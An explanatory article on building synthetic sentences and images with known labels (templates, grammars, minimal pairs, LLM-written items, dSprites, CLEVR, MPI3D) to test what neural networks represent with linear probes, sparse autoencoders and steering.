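# Testing what neural networks represent with synthetic data whose attributes are known

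## Why build data in order to test what a model represents?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Training adjusts the network's internal weights automatically, and the people who ran the training cannot tell by looking what a given number stands for. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, therefore look for properties they already know. They feed in sentences whose tense they know, or pictures whose colours they know, and check whether they can recover the tense or colour from the network's numbers.

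In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of what networks represent back to two early works. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn concepts spread across many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers made such checks routine and catalogued a large number of properties present in one model or another. Barez and colleagues still urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of a property. Much of the answer depends on the sentences or pictures used in the test.

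### The basic terms

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The model's layers then rewrite this list in sequence. The numbers at a given layer are called *activations*. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes of three commonly studied models: GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, a version of Google's Gemma has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers, and a version of Meta's Llama has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. GPT-2 therefore computes 12 successive lists of 768 numbers for the token "helped" in "The doctor helped the student".

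An *attribute* is a property of an item, such as tense. A *label* is the attribute's recorded value for one item, such as "past" for the sentence about the doctor. For a picture of a red square, the attribute might be colour and the label "red".

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as a sentence's tense, from a model's activations. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per sentence, and two past-tense sentences gave (4, 1) and (3, 1) while two present-tense ones gave (1, 3) and (0, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives a positive result for the past tense and a negative one for the present, so that subtraction is a linear probe. With 768 numbers per sentence, the probe multiplies each number by its own weight. A fitting procedure picks the weights from labelled examples while the model stays frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*,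 points out that the probe's score depends on the choice of probe and the dataset used for probing, as well as on the model and its training data.

A *direction* is an arrow in the space of activations along which items with different labels separate. In the toy case, it points towards a larger first number and a smaller second one. The best-known example comes from word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems assigned to words, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Such regularities do not always hold. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. They conclude that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset.

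Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can be trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to turn each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, almost all of them zero for any one input, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the activations as the product of a "small set of active features" from a large pool. For GPT-2, where each list has 768 activations, the pool holds about 32,000 features. The most famous feature, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model's text drifted towards the bridge. But the features come without names, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for, and items with known labels help with that too.

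### What goes wrong with collected sentences

The obvious way to get labelled sentences is to take them from books and have a program label them. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) did this in *What you can cram into a single vector*. They drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, ran an automatic parser over them, and used the results to make ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. The tasks included predicting the tense of the main verb, whether its subject was singular or plural, and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. They tested encoders, which are networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector.

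Every class had the same number of examples, and no main verb form appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not pass the tense task by memorising verbs. Two difficulties remained, and both come from the material.

Some of Conneau and colleagues' labels were wrong. A trained linguist on the team checked 200 test sentences and found 85% of the tense labels correct, though a sample of that size fixes the figure only to within about five points either way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) derived tense labels with its own parser-based rules, and these matched the originals 89.37% of the time. Such errors can inflate a model's score as well as add noise to it. Conneau and colleagues had trained one encoder to produce the output of the same parser that supplied the labels. It scored 95.1% on subject number, although the hand check had found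 only 88% of those labels correct. The encoder had learned the parser's mistakes along with the grammar, and repeating them counted as correct.

The other difficulty is that attributes keep company in natural text. In 95.2% of the test sentences the tense of the main verb was also the commonest tense in the sentence. A method that never finds the main verb, and only registers which tense predominates, can therefore do very well. The tense scores of Conneau and colleagues show how little the task demanded:

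| What the classifier had to go on | Tense accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.0% |
| Sentence length alone | 56.5% |
| Which words occur | 77.7% |
| The average of the word vectors | 89.1% |
| An untrained encoder | 89.2% |
| The same encoder, trained to translate English into German | 90.5% |

An average of word vectors discards word order, so it does not show which clause is the main one, yet it came within 1.5 points of the trained translator. The untrained encoder had random weights but received ready-made word vectors as input. Conneau and colleagues attribute these results to the ordinary redundancy of language. They do not consider this redundancy a confound, which is something that varies with the label and that a probe could read instead. That is fair if the aim is to learn whether the vector retains some kind of tense information. But the redundancy is a confound for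 anyone testing whether the encoder has identified which verb governs the sentence.

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, cite an earlier test of word order, built from natural sentences, on which a model that averaged its word vectors scored 70%, where guessing gives 50%. An averaged vector cannot contain the order of the words, so the extra 20 points must have come from regularities in the language, such as which of two words usually comes earlier.

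Annotating by hand improves the labels but doesn't make the distribution more even. For *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) wanted sentences in all twelve English combinations of tense and aspect (aspect is the difference between "drove", "was driving" and "had driven"). They started with hand-annotated news text. After they removed the ambiguous sentences, most of the rest were in the simple aspect, and some combinations had fewer than ten examples. They added sentences generated by GPT-4o for the underrepresented combinations.

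### What building the data gives

Ettinger and colleagues used a program that generates sentences from descriptions of events. Each description specifies who helps whom, the tense, whether the sentence is active or passive, and whether it contains a negation. Fixed rules then turn the description into a sentence, so the label is known in advance and doesn't have to be inferred with a parser. The same event can produce "the professor helped the student" or "the student was helped by the professor", so a probe can't identify the helper just by which noun comes first. Ettinger and colleagues also used the averaged word vectors, which contain no information about word order, to check the dataset. If that model beats chance on a task that requires word order, other cues in the dataset are revealing the answer, and the researchers can remove them.

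Researchers who generate their own sentences can decide which attributes occur together. In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) combined 3 sentence templates with 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities to make 720,000 sentences of the type "in *year*, *name* was a *occupation* in *city*". In this *crossed design*, every city occurs equally often with every occupation, so knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Image researchers had long had such datasets, including dSprites, which consists of simple generated shapes, but Zhang and colleagues found nothing comparable for text.

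The designer can also reintroduce a correlation at a chosen strength. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then made pairs of values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the training data. Their probes separated the attributes up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. They could not have run this experiment on sentences from books, because they would have had no way to set the correlation.

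Finally, built data can include *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of items that differ in only one attribute. "The doctor helped the student" and "The doctor helps the student" have the same topic, length and participants, so any difference between the model's activations on them comes from the tense or from the letters that mark it.

Building data this way limits its variety. To keep every combination plausible, Ettinger and colleagues used only nouns for people and only verbs that any of those people could perform or undergo. A probe's success on such sentences does not show that it would also succeed on text as varied as a novel.

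### One run of the procedure

A synthetic dataset could contain every combination of 10 subjects, 20 verbs and 10 objects, with each combination written in the past and the present, both as a statement and as a question. One combination would give "The doctor helped the student", "The doctor helps the student", "Did the doctor help the student?" and "Does the doctor help the student?" The dataset would have 8,000 sentences, half of them in the past tense, and both tenses would occur equally often with every combination of sentence type, subject, verb and object.

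The next step is to run each sentence through GPT-2 and store the activations at the closing full stop or question mark. Information in GPT-2 flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. With 12 layers of 768 numbers for each of 8,000 sentences, this comes to about 74 million numbers. GPT-2 doesn't need to be run again after this, and its weights have not changed.

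The experimenter then sets aside the 2,000 sentences that contain five of the verbs, trains one probe per layer on the other 6,000, and tests how well each probe predicts the tense of the held-out sentences. Guessing would score 50%. If the probe at layer 6 scores 99%, memorising the verbs can't explain the result, because the test verbs are new to the probe. But the probe may still have learned something shallow, such as detecting traces of "did" and the ending "-ed". In a harder version, the experimenter trains the probe only on statements and tests it on questions, where the main verb has no past ending.

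Klerings and colleagues ran a full-sized version on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They combined the activations of all tokens in a sentence into one vector, trained a probe at every layer, and tested the probes on 281 sentences from a separate benchmark. The best probes identified past, present and future without error in both models. But probes already scored above 90% on the embedding layer, which contains the input vectors before the model processes any context, so the words themselves provide most of the information needed to identify tense.

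### Three claims that a high score does not settle together

A result like this invites three different statements about the model:

1. A probe can recover the label from the activations.
2. The attribute accounts for much of how the representation is organised.
3. The model uses the attribute in producing its output.

A probe's score directly measures only how well a quantity can be recovered from a network's activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how much this can differ from how the activations are organised. They fed two known quantities into a small network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing. They then predicted the activations from the two quantities. The quantities explained about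 a fifth of the variation in the random network's activations, compared with 99% in a wide network trained to report them under a penalty on large weights. The linear readout's score was practically the same for both networks.

Even when a probe can recover an attribute from a model, the model may not use that attribute in its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave some of them only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. Without them, accuracy dropped to the low sixties, and the two kinds of encoder still scored about the same.

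To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to interfere with the model's representation of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could recover the depth of nesting from the activations, but deleting the directions the probe used did not change accuracy on the harder test sets. Blocking the model's link from a closing bracket to its matching opening one cut accuracy by almost 97 percentage points. The models had two layers, and further interventions suggested that the deleted information plays some part in forming that link, so the result doesn't show that the information is unused. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. A linear readout can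 often recover which category a word belongs to, but the corresponding directions have only weak control over the words the model predicts.

The evidence for tense is more favourable. Klerings and colleagues added a tense direction to the model's activations as it generated text, a technique called *steering*. When the model could write any sentence, steering produced a well-formed sentence in the intended tense 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. When the task was to copy or convert a given sentence, the best result was 73%.

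## How are sentences with known labels built?

Researchers build labelled sentences in four main ways: with templates and word lists, with probabilistic grammars, as minimal pairs, or by having a language model write to a specification and then checking the output. Many datasets combine these methods, which differ mainly in how tightly the designer controls the wording and how reliable the labels are.

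### Templates and grammars

A template is a sentence with gaps. For "The *noun* *verb*", a program takes a noun from one list and a verb form from another, writes out the sentence, and stores its choices as the labels. *SCWAD probing data*, a collection of probing tasks, instead takes its labels from a grammatical annotation of the sentences, with the same risk of error as in the parsed sentences of Conneau and colleagues.

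Templates fix the word order completely, so if the verb is always the third word, a probe may succeed by detecting the word's position instead of whether it is a verb. Small grammatical adjustments can also leak information. In "was a teacher" and "was an engineer", the article narrows down the occupation before it appears.

A probabilistic grammar replaces the single template with a set of rules, each with its own probability. One rule might make a sentence a statement half the time and a question the other half. Further rules pick the past or present tense, a singular or plural subject, one of 20 nouns and one of 25 verbs. The probability of any sentence is the product of the probabilities of these choices, here ½ × ½ × ½ × 1/20 × 1/25, or 1 in 4,000. Rules can also refer to themselves. A noun phrase may contain a clause that contains another noun phrase, as in "the dog that the cat chased",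 so a few rules can produce sentences with many different structures.

Random sampling from a grammar this small produces duplicates and uneven counts. Of 4,000 sentences drawn at random, only about 2,530 would be distinct, and copies of the same sentence could end up in both the training and the test data. The eight combinations of tense, type and number would average 500 sentences each, with a standard deviation of about 21. It is better to list every possible sentence once and sample randomly only when a grammar is too large to list. The probabilities are still useful when the designer wants attributes to be correlated. For instance, making 80% of the questions past tense ties tense to sentence type. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlations in their four-attribute grammar in a similar way.

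### A worked example

Take the small grammar above and list everything it can produce. It crosses tense, sentence type and subject number, which gives eight cells:

| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Past statement | The dog barked. | The dogs barked. |
| Present statement | The dog barks. | The dogs bark. |
| Past question | Did the dog bark? | Did the dogs bark? |
| Present question | Does the dog bark? | Do the dogs bark? |

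With 20 nouns and 25 verbs, each cell contains 500 sentences and the whole dataset contains 4,000. Half of all the sentences are in the past tense, as are half of the questions, half of the sentences with plural subjects, and half of the sentences with each verb.

Every noun in the word lists has to make sense as the subject of every verb, so "sleep" is better than "bark" if the nouns include "nurse" ("bark" is used here because its forms are easy to see). The lists also have to exclude "sheep", because "The sheep slept" could be singular or plural, and "quit", because "The nurses quit" could be past or present. With either word, the program would write the same sentence twice and give it contradictory labels.

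Even with clean lists, tense is not always marked on the same word. In "The dog barked" the main verb marks it, but in "Did the dog bark?" the auxiliary does and the main verb is bare. The form "bark" appears in five of the eight cells and in both tenses. If a probe trained only on statements has learned that "-ed" means past, it will label every question present, because none contains "-ed", and score 50%.

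If the training data includes both questions and statements, the probe can learn the signs of tense in both. A classifier that knows only which whole words occur in a sentence, tested on verbs it has never seen, gets every question right from "did", "do" or "does". On the statements it can only guess, because the unfamiliar verb is the only word that carries the tense. It scores 75% overall, so a probe has to beat 75% on this dataset, even though the two tenses are balanced.

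Sentence type is even easier to detect from surface features. Every question ends in a question mark, so a probe on the last token's activations can succeed by recognising that character. Deleting the punctuation does not solve the problem, because every question is also one word longer than the matching statement and starts with a form of "do".

A better repair is to change the verb form to one like "was barking". In lower case and without punctuation, "The dog was barking" and "Was the dog barking" differ only in word order. But "is", "are", "was" and "were" now mark the tense in every sentence, whatever the main verb, so holding out verbs no longer makes the tense test harder. On that test, the accuracy of the classifier that is given only which words occur rises from 75% to 100%. This change makes the test of sentence type fair but the test of tense trivial, so a careful designer would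 use a separate dataset for each.

Adding commands as a third sentence type would raise the number of cells from eight to twelve, but the four new cells cannot be filled because a command such as "Bark!" has no tense and no stated subject. Each verb also yields only one command, so there would be 25 commands compared with 2,000 statements and 2,000 questions. Labelling the commands "present" would nominally fill two of the cells, but a command's tense label would then be predictable from its sentence type. The designer can leave commands out or put them in a separate dataset without tense labels.

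The last decision is how to split the sentences into training and test sets. A random split could put "The dog barked" in the training set and "The dogs barked" in the test set, though the two are nearly the same. Holding out five verbs and four nouns is stricter. The test set then has the 160 sentences in which both words are new, the training set has the 2,560 in which neither is held out, and the remaining 1,280, which mix old and new words, go unused. But the 160 test sentences are not independent, because they share only five verbs. If the probe fails on one unusual verb, it may fail on all 32 sentences that contain it.

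### Datasets modelled on image collections

The image collection dSprites has 737,280 pictures, which cover every combination of five attributes. M'Charrak (2018), in *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing (NLP) using Variational Autoencoders (VAE)*, a master's thesis, built a counterpart for text called dSentences. It has nine attributes:

- the pair of verb and object, such as "eat" and "fruit" (1,100 pairs, written by hand)
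- tense (past, present, future)
- person (first, second, third)
- subject number, object number and gender
- sentence type (statement or question)
- negation
- whether the verb is progressive ("is eating") or not

The generator first puts the verb into the right form, along with any auxiliary and negation. It then makes the object plural if necessary, adds "the", and joins the two parts.

M'Charrak gives the size of dSentences as 576,000 sentences, but the listed values multiply to 633,600. The smaller figure would fit 1,000 pairs of verb and object instead of 1,100. *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (Mercatali and Freitas, 2021) used a version with only 37,000 sentences, so results on "dSentences" may come from quite different sets of sentences.

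The labels have a more serious problem. The subjects are pronouns, and M'Charrak acknowledges that "I", "you", "we" and "they" give no clue to gender. Of the six combinations of person and number, only the third person singular ("he" or "she") shows gender, so even a perfect reader would have to guess in five sixths of the cases. That limits accuracy to about 58% on a balanced test, so a model with a poor gender score may still have picked up all the information in the sentences. "You" can also be singular or plural, which limits accuracy on subject number to about 83%.

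The thesis used dSentences to study variational autoencoders, networks that compress each sentence into a short code and rebuild the sentence from it. The aim was *disentanglement*, where each part of the code carries information about only one attribute. With a code of continuous numbers, the models never learned the verb-object pair or the number of the object. A code made of discrete categories captured both at one setting, but only after about 20 passes through the data.

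M'Charrak also scrambled the code before the network rebuilt the sentence. The share of correct words stayed fairly high, since words such as "the" occur in every sentence, but the attributes were mostly wrong. Built sentences are so alike that counting correct words can hide a complete failure, so M'Charrak scored each attribute separately.

Mercatali and Freitas changed one part of the code at a time and checked whether only one attribute changed in the rebuilt sentence. Their model, which also used discrete categories, passed for eight of the nine attributes, and the best other model passed for seven. No model passed for the progressive. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because they gave it nine variables with the correct number of values for each, and a continuous code cannot incorporate that information.

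Zhang and colleagues built two datasets that differ in difficulty. The easier one, YNOC, consists of 720,000 sentences, each of which gives a person's year, name, occupation and city. Each set of facts appears in three word orders, so a word's position does not identify its attribute.

The harder one, POS (for "part of speech"), has a basic pattern of noun, verb, noun and final punctuation, with four optional slots for adjectives, an adverb and a preposition. Including or omitting each slot gives 16 simple structures, and joining two of these with a conjunction gives 279 more. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most five words for each part of speech and capped each structure at 10,000 sentences, for a total of about 2.87 million. They did not try to make the sentences meaningful, and the grammar permits strings such as "dogs want of cats."

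In POS, the attributes are the parts of speech, and the value of "adjective" is whichever adjective the sentence contains. A sentence with no adjective therefore has no value for that attribute, and a sentence with two adjectives has two values. Commands have the same problem, but Zhang and colleagues kept it in POS on purpose because natural sentences don't always have every attribute either.

Several kinds of autoencoder were trained on both datasets, five times each. Their average scores were close together, but each model's scores varied widely between runs, so no model was clearly the best. A variant that pushes most of the numbers in its code towards zero did well on YNOC but worse than a plain autoencoder on POS.

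The scores used to measure disentanglement were also part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues made up a toy dataset with four attributes and wrote a perfect code for it by hand, with one number per attribute. Three of the six standard measures gave this code 100 out of 100, and the other three gave it 81, 66 and 5. When they spread each attribute over two numbers, the score of 81 dropped to 6. They could run this check only because they had written the data and knew what a perfect code looked like.

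### Keeping word cues out of the test

All of these designs balance the labels against one another, but individual words can still predict the label. Ettinger and colleagues designed their generator to prevent this. The user describes part of an event, such as a professor helping someone, and marks it as required or forbidden. The generator places that part in a main or a subordinate clause, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping", and fills the remaining slots from the vocabulary.

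The sentences were used in two tasks, each testing one part of meaning. In the first, a classifier received a sentence's vector, a noun and a verb, and had to decide whether the noun named who performed the action. In the second, each sentence had two verbs and one negation, and the classifier had to decide whether a given verb was the negated one. Adverbs were inserted, as in "is not actually helping", so that the negation was not always next to its verb.

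Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test items. These were split so that no noun-verb pair tested in the first task had occurred as a pair in training, and the negation test used adverbs that were absent from training. The nouns and verbs in the pairs came from a list of only 14, because the classifier had to learn how each of them shows up in a sentence vector.

The controls worked. An average of word vectors, which contains no word order, scored 51.3% on the first task and 50.9% on the second, about chance. It scored 55.0% on a simpler task, deciding whether the noun comes before the verb. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to a slight bias that remained because they asked only about noun-verb pairs.

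With the word cues removed, three of the four sentence encoders that Ettinger and colleagues tested scored only 62% to 64% on who did what, and the fourth was at chance. All four identified which word came first at least 86% of the time, so they had kept word order but not much of the meaning that depends on it. On negation, three encoders scored above 96%. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these encoders link "not" to the next verb, a shortcut that works on the test sentences but would fail on others. The test design ruled out shortcuts based on single words, but not this one.

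### Minimal pairs with varied wording

Minimal pairs control the wording more tightly than a balanced dataset does. The usual procedure is to write a template with one slot that has two alternatives, fill the other slots identically, and store the two sentences together. However, a result could then concern either the attribute or just the two words in that slot. If every pair contrasts "who" with "that", a method may show only how the model processes the word "who", not how it represents questions in general.

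Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, took several steps to prevent this. They studied sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end at "liked" because "who" is the verb's object. If "that" replaces "who", the verb needs an object after it, such as "her". They built such pairs for seven constructions, filled them from a vocabulary of 4,275 words, and varied the opening word and the word after the verb. They also used every pair in both directions, which balances the labels exactly.

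For each construction, they wrote a second template and filled it with words that did not occur in the training data. They then compared two ways of locating the information in the model. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that changing the activations along it changes the next word. Activation patching copies activations from one sentence of the pair into the model's run on the other and involves no training.

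Both methods, the trained direction and patching, found effects on sentences like those in the training data. With the new template and vocabulary, the trained direction no longer worked reliably, while patching gave the same overall results as before. Patching also identified the same parts of the model on 20 natural sentences. Because the template and vocabulary changed together, it is unclear which of them the trained direction had depended on. A test set with the old template and vocabulary would not have revealed the problem.

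The language can limit how much the sentences vary. Kumon and Yanaka also studied words such as "any", which need a suitable context and can appear in "No student liked any" but not in "The student liked any". They wanted to compare eight contexts, and only "any" and "ever" fit all eight, so they could use only those two words in that comparison.

### Sentences written by a language model

Language models can generate more varied sentences than templates can. The designer writes a specification for each combination of attributes, such as "a past-tense question with a plural subject, eight to twelve words long", and asks for the same number of sentences for each. The designer then checks the sentences, because the labels record what was requested and the model may not have followed the request. The model may also add clues to the label, for example by putting "yesterday" in the past-tense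 sentences.

Some researchers use a language model only to propose phrases that fill fixed sentence structures, as in *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026). People then rated a sample of the sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and, separately, for whether they made sense. Separate ratings are useful because a grammatical sentence can still be absurd.

For larger collections, programs check the sentences first. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in four languages, needed sentences that contradict a stereotype and paraphrases of it. Automatic filters kept a contradicting sentence only if a model scored the contradiction above 0.8, and a paraphrase only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.7. Native speakers of each language then judged 100 pairs of each kind.

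A dataset can pass a majority vote and still contain many items that people find doubtful, so how many people agree on an item can matter as much as which answer most of them choose. In *CxMP* (2026), three people judged each of 896 automatically generated items. The majority picked the intended answer for 96.65% of the items, and all three gave the same answer for 83.59%. For sentences with "let alone", the majority picked the intended answer for 97% of the items, but all three people agreed on only 66%.

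In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering. They wanted directions that steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They had GPT-4o write pairs of clue lists. Both lists in a pair included clues that fit either word, such as "money", and each list also had clues that fit only one word, such as "teller" for "bank" and "bonds" for "treasury".

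The raw lists had many faults. Some contained the target word or a form of it, such as "teaching" for "teacher". Some were too general ("thing", "place") or included clues about another subject, such as railways in a list for "airport". In some pairs, one list used single nouns and the other used whole definitions, so a direction built from them would have captured the difference in format. Four filters reduced 500 pairs of lists to about 130 for each pair of words.

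Wang and colleagues then left out one filter at a time and had GPT-4o rate the steered text from 0 (no shift towards the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). These are the averages over 15 target words on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Filter left out | What it removes | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.28 |
| Word rules | Leaked words, near-synonyms, empty words, lists of unequal length | 1.18 |
| Check by GPT-4o | Lists that fail any of six yes/no questions | 1.11 |
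| Probe | Lists that the model's own activations do not separate well | 0.84 |
| Duplicates | Lists that share more than 85% of their words | 1.26 |

Removing duplicates hardly changed the steering score, but it matters more in a probing experiment, where a probe could succeed by memorizing training sentences that are nearly identical to test sentences. The word rules also need to fit the task. When Wang and colleagues moved from nouns to behaviours such as honesty, they switched off the check for near-synonyms because it was removing good clues like "truthful".

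The filter with the largest effect trains a probe on the model's activations and keeps the lists only if the probe can tell the two sides apart. This makes sense for steering, where the aim is to find a direction that works. A probing study cannot use this filter, because it would discard the cases in which the model does not represent the attribute. It would also make the data systematically easier, since abstract words such as "luck" generally scored lower on this filter than concrete ones such as "clinic".

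A language model that checks sentences can introduce the same circularity less visibly. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence, where a model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. If the model that validates the pairs tends to prefer the same sentences as the model under test, validation removes the pairs that the tested model would have failed. The study had three language models validate 348 English pairs, each with individual judgments from about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each with judgments from 12. It found that validation made the benchmarks easier for language models.

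Any filter can also unbalance a crossed design. If a check rejects 10% of 500 statements and 40% of 500 questions, 450 statements and 300 questions remain, and a classifier that always answers "statement" is right 60% of the time. The designer has to recount the sentences in each cell after the last filter, then generate more questions or drop some statements.

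## How are images with known colour, shape and position built?

A renderer is a program that turns a list of values into an image. To draw a heart, the researcher gives it the heart's size, angle and position, and keeps those exact values as the image's labels. The labels can still record something that the image does not show.

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe *dSprites* as a "unit test" of disentanglement for models trained without labels. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, drawn in one of 6 sizes, at one of 40 angles, and in one of 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. The labels also include colour, but it is always white, so the original dSprites can't be used to test for colour.

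The images come in a fixed order, and an image's number is enough to work out its labels. Google's *dsprites reloading example* (2017) explains the conversion. Vertical position changes fastest, then horizontal position, angle, size and shape. Counting from zero, image 300,000 breaks down as

300,000 = 1 × 245,760 + 1 × 40,960 + 12 × 1,024 + 31 × 32 + 0,

so it shows the second shape (an ellipse) at the second-smallest size and the thirteenth angle, in the last horizontal and the first vertical position.

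Because of the file's order, anyone who trains a probe on the first 80% of the images and tests it on the rest will test it only on hearts. Shuffling solves that problem but, as with sentences, puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, because Matthey and colleagues made the steps between settings as small as the 64-by-64 grid could show.

### Every combination once, or a random sample

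*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) also uses a complete grid. Each image shows one object in a simple room. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (2022) lists the objects as a cube, a cylinder, a sphere and a pill. The 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 angles combine to give 480,000 images. Position is not an attribute. Like dSprites, the dataset was used to test disentanglement, in a 2018 paper by Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih.

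MPI3D applies the same idea to real objects. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues mounted 3D-printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed black box and photographed them. They used every combination of 6 colours, 6 shapes, 2 sizes, 3 camera heights, 3 background colours and 40 settings for each of the arm's two joints, which gave 1,036,800 photographs. (They mention four shapes at one point, but they list six, and only six gives this total.) The joint angles take the place of position labels because they determine where the object is. They also rendered the whole set twice with the same labels, once in simple graphics and once realistically, to test whether what a model learns from rendered images carries over to photographs.

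A complete grid becomes impractical once a scene contains several objects. CLEVR has 3 shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials and 8 colours, which make 96 kinds of object. Ignoring position, there are 152,096 ways to choose three objects and about 29 trillion ways to choose ten. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, therefore sampled scenes of three to ten objects at random and rendered 100,000 of them. They made CLEVR to test whether systems that answer questions about images can count, compare and reason, and they generated about a million questions for it. A typical question is how many objects are either small cylinders or metal things.

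Attributes are exactly independent in a grid but only roughly independent in a random sample, and rules about which scenes are valid can make them dependent. Johnson and colleagues, for example, did not let objects intersect and required each one to be at least partly visible. Ten large objects have to spread out more than ten small ones, so in crowded scenes the spacing gives some information about size.

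Scenes with several objects also complicate the labels, because "red" describes one object rather than the whole image, and "the colour of the cube" is ambiguous if there are two cubes. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* avoids this problem in scenes of three sprites by giving them colours that put them in a fixed order. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) describes Multi-dSprites, in which two to five coloured shapes are placed at random and may cover one another, so a shape can be mostly hidden but still have a full set of labels.

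With either kind of dataset, the designer can leave out chosen combinations. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes a version of CLEVR called CoGenT, in which the training and test images pair colours with shapes differently. In 3D Shapes, holding out cubes of one colour would set aside 12,000 images. The probe's training data would still include that colour on other shapes, and cubes in other colours.

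Crossing the attributes matters because a network trained on images where they always go together can rely mainly on one of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, added colours to dSprites and trained three types of network on images in which colour, shape, size and angle each predicted the correct answer. They then tested the networks on images that combined the values in other ways. All three types had relied mainly on colour, and two scored no better than chance on the other attributes. Training accuracy alone would have suggested that the networks had learned shape.

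### A label that the image does not determine

A square looks the same after a quarter turn, but dSprites gives it a different angle label. The 40 angles are evenly spaced from 0 to 360 degrees with both ends included, so each step is 360/39, or about 9.23 degrees. Ten steps make 92.3 degrees, and a square turned that far looks like one turned by 2.3 degrees. The image labelled 92.3 therefore differs from the image labelled 0 by only a few pixels along the edges. A probe that told them apart would have learned the spacing of the 40 settings and not much about orientation. An ellipse looks the same after a half turn and a heart only after a full turn, but even for hearts the labels 0 and 360 describe the same image.

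A second problem comes from how the label is written. Suppose a network represents a heart's angle θ perfectly, as a point on a circle with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. Hearts at 359 degrees and 1 degree then have almost the same activations. If the label is a single number, a linear probe has to output 359 for one and 1 for the other, which it can't do because a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ has no jumps. The best linear fit, with the angle in radians, is π − 2 sin θ, which accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variation in the label. If the researcher replaces the label with the pair cos θ and sin θ, the same kind of probe recovers both exactly from the same activations.

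For squares, anything computed from the image alone has to repeat every quarter turn. The natural circle is then cos 4θ and sin 4θ, and the usual sine and cosine coding fails completely:

| Shape | What the activations contain | How the label is coded | Variation a linear probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | cos θ, sin θ | θ as one number | 61% |
| Heart | cos θ, sin θ | cos θ and sin θ | 100% |
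| Square | cos 4θ, sin 4θ | θ as one number | 4% |
| Square | cos 4θ, sin 4θ | cos θ and sin θ | 0% |
| Square | cos 4θ, sin 4θ | cos 4θ and sin 4θ | 100% |

These figures hold if all angles are equally common. Even an ideal observer, who sees exactly how far the square is tilted but has to guess which quarter turn it is in, could account for only one sixteenth of the variation in θ, so the low scores for the square are not evidence of a flaw in the network.

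The same break at 0 and 360 degrees affects programs that estimate how far an image has been rotated. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) compares five methods designed to handle it. Colour can have this problem too, because hue is circular and values near 0 and near 1 are both red.

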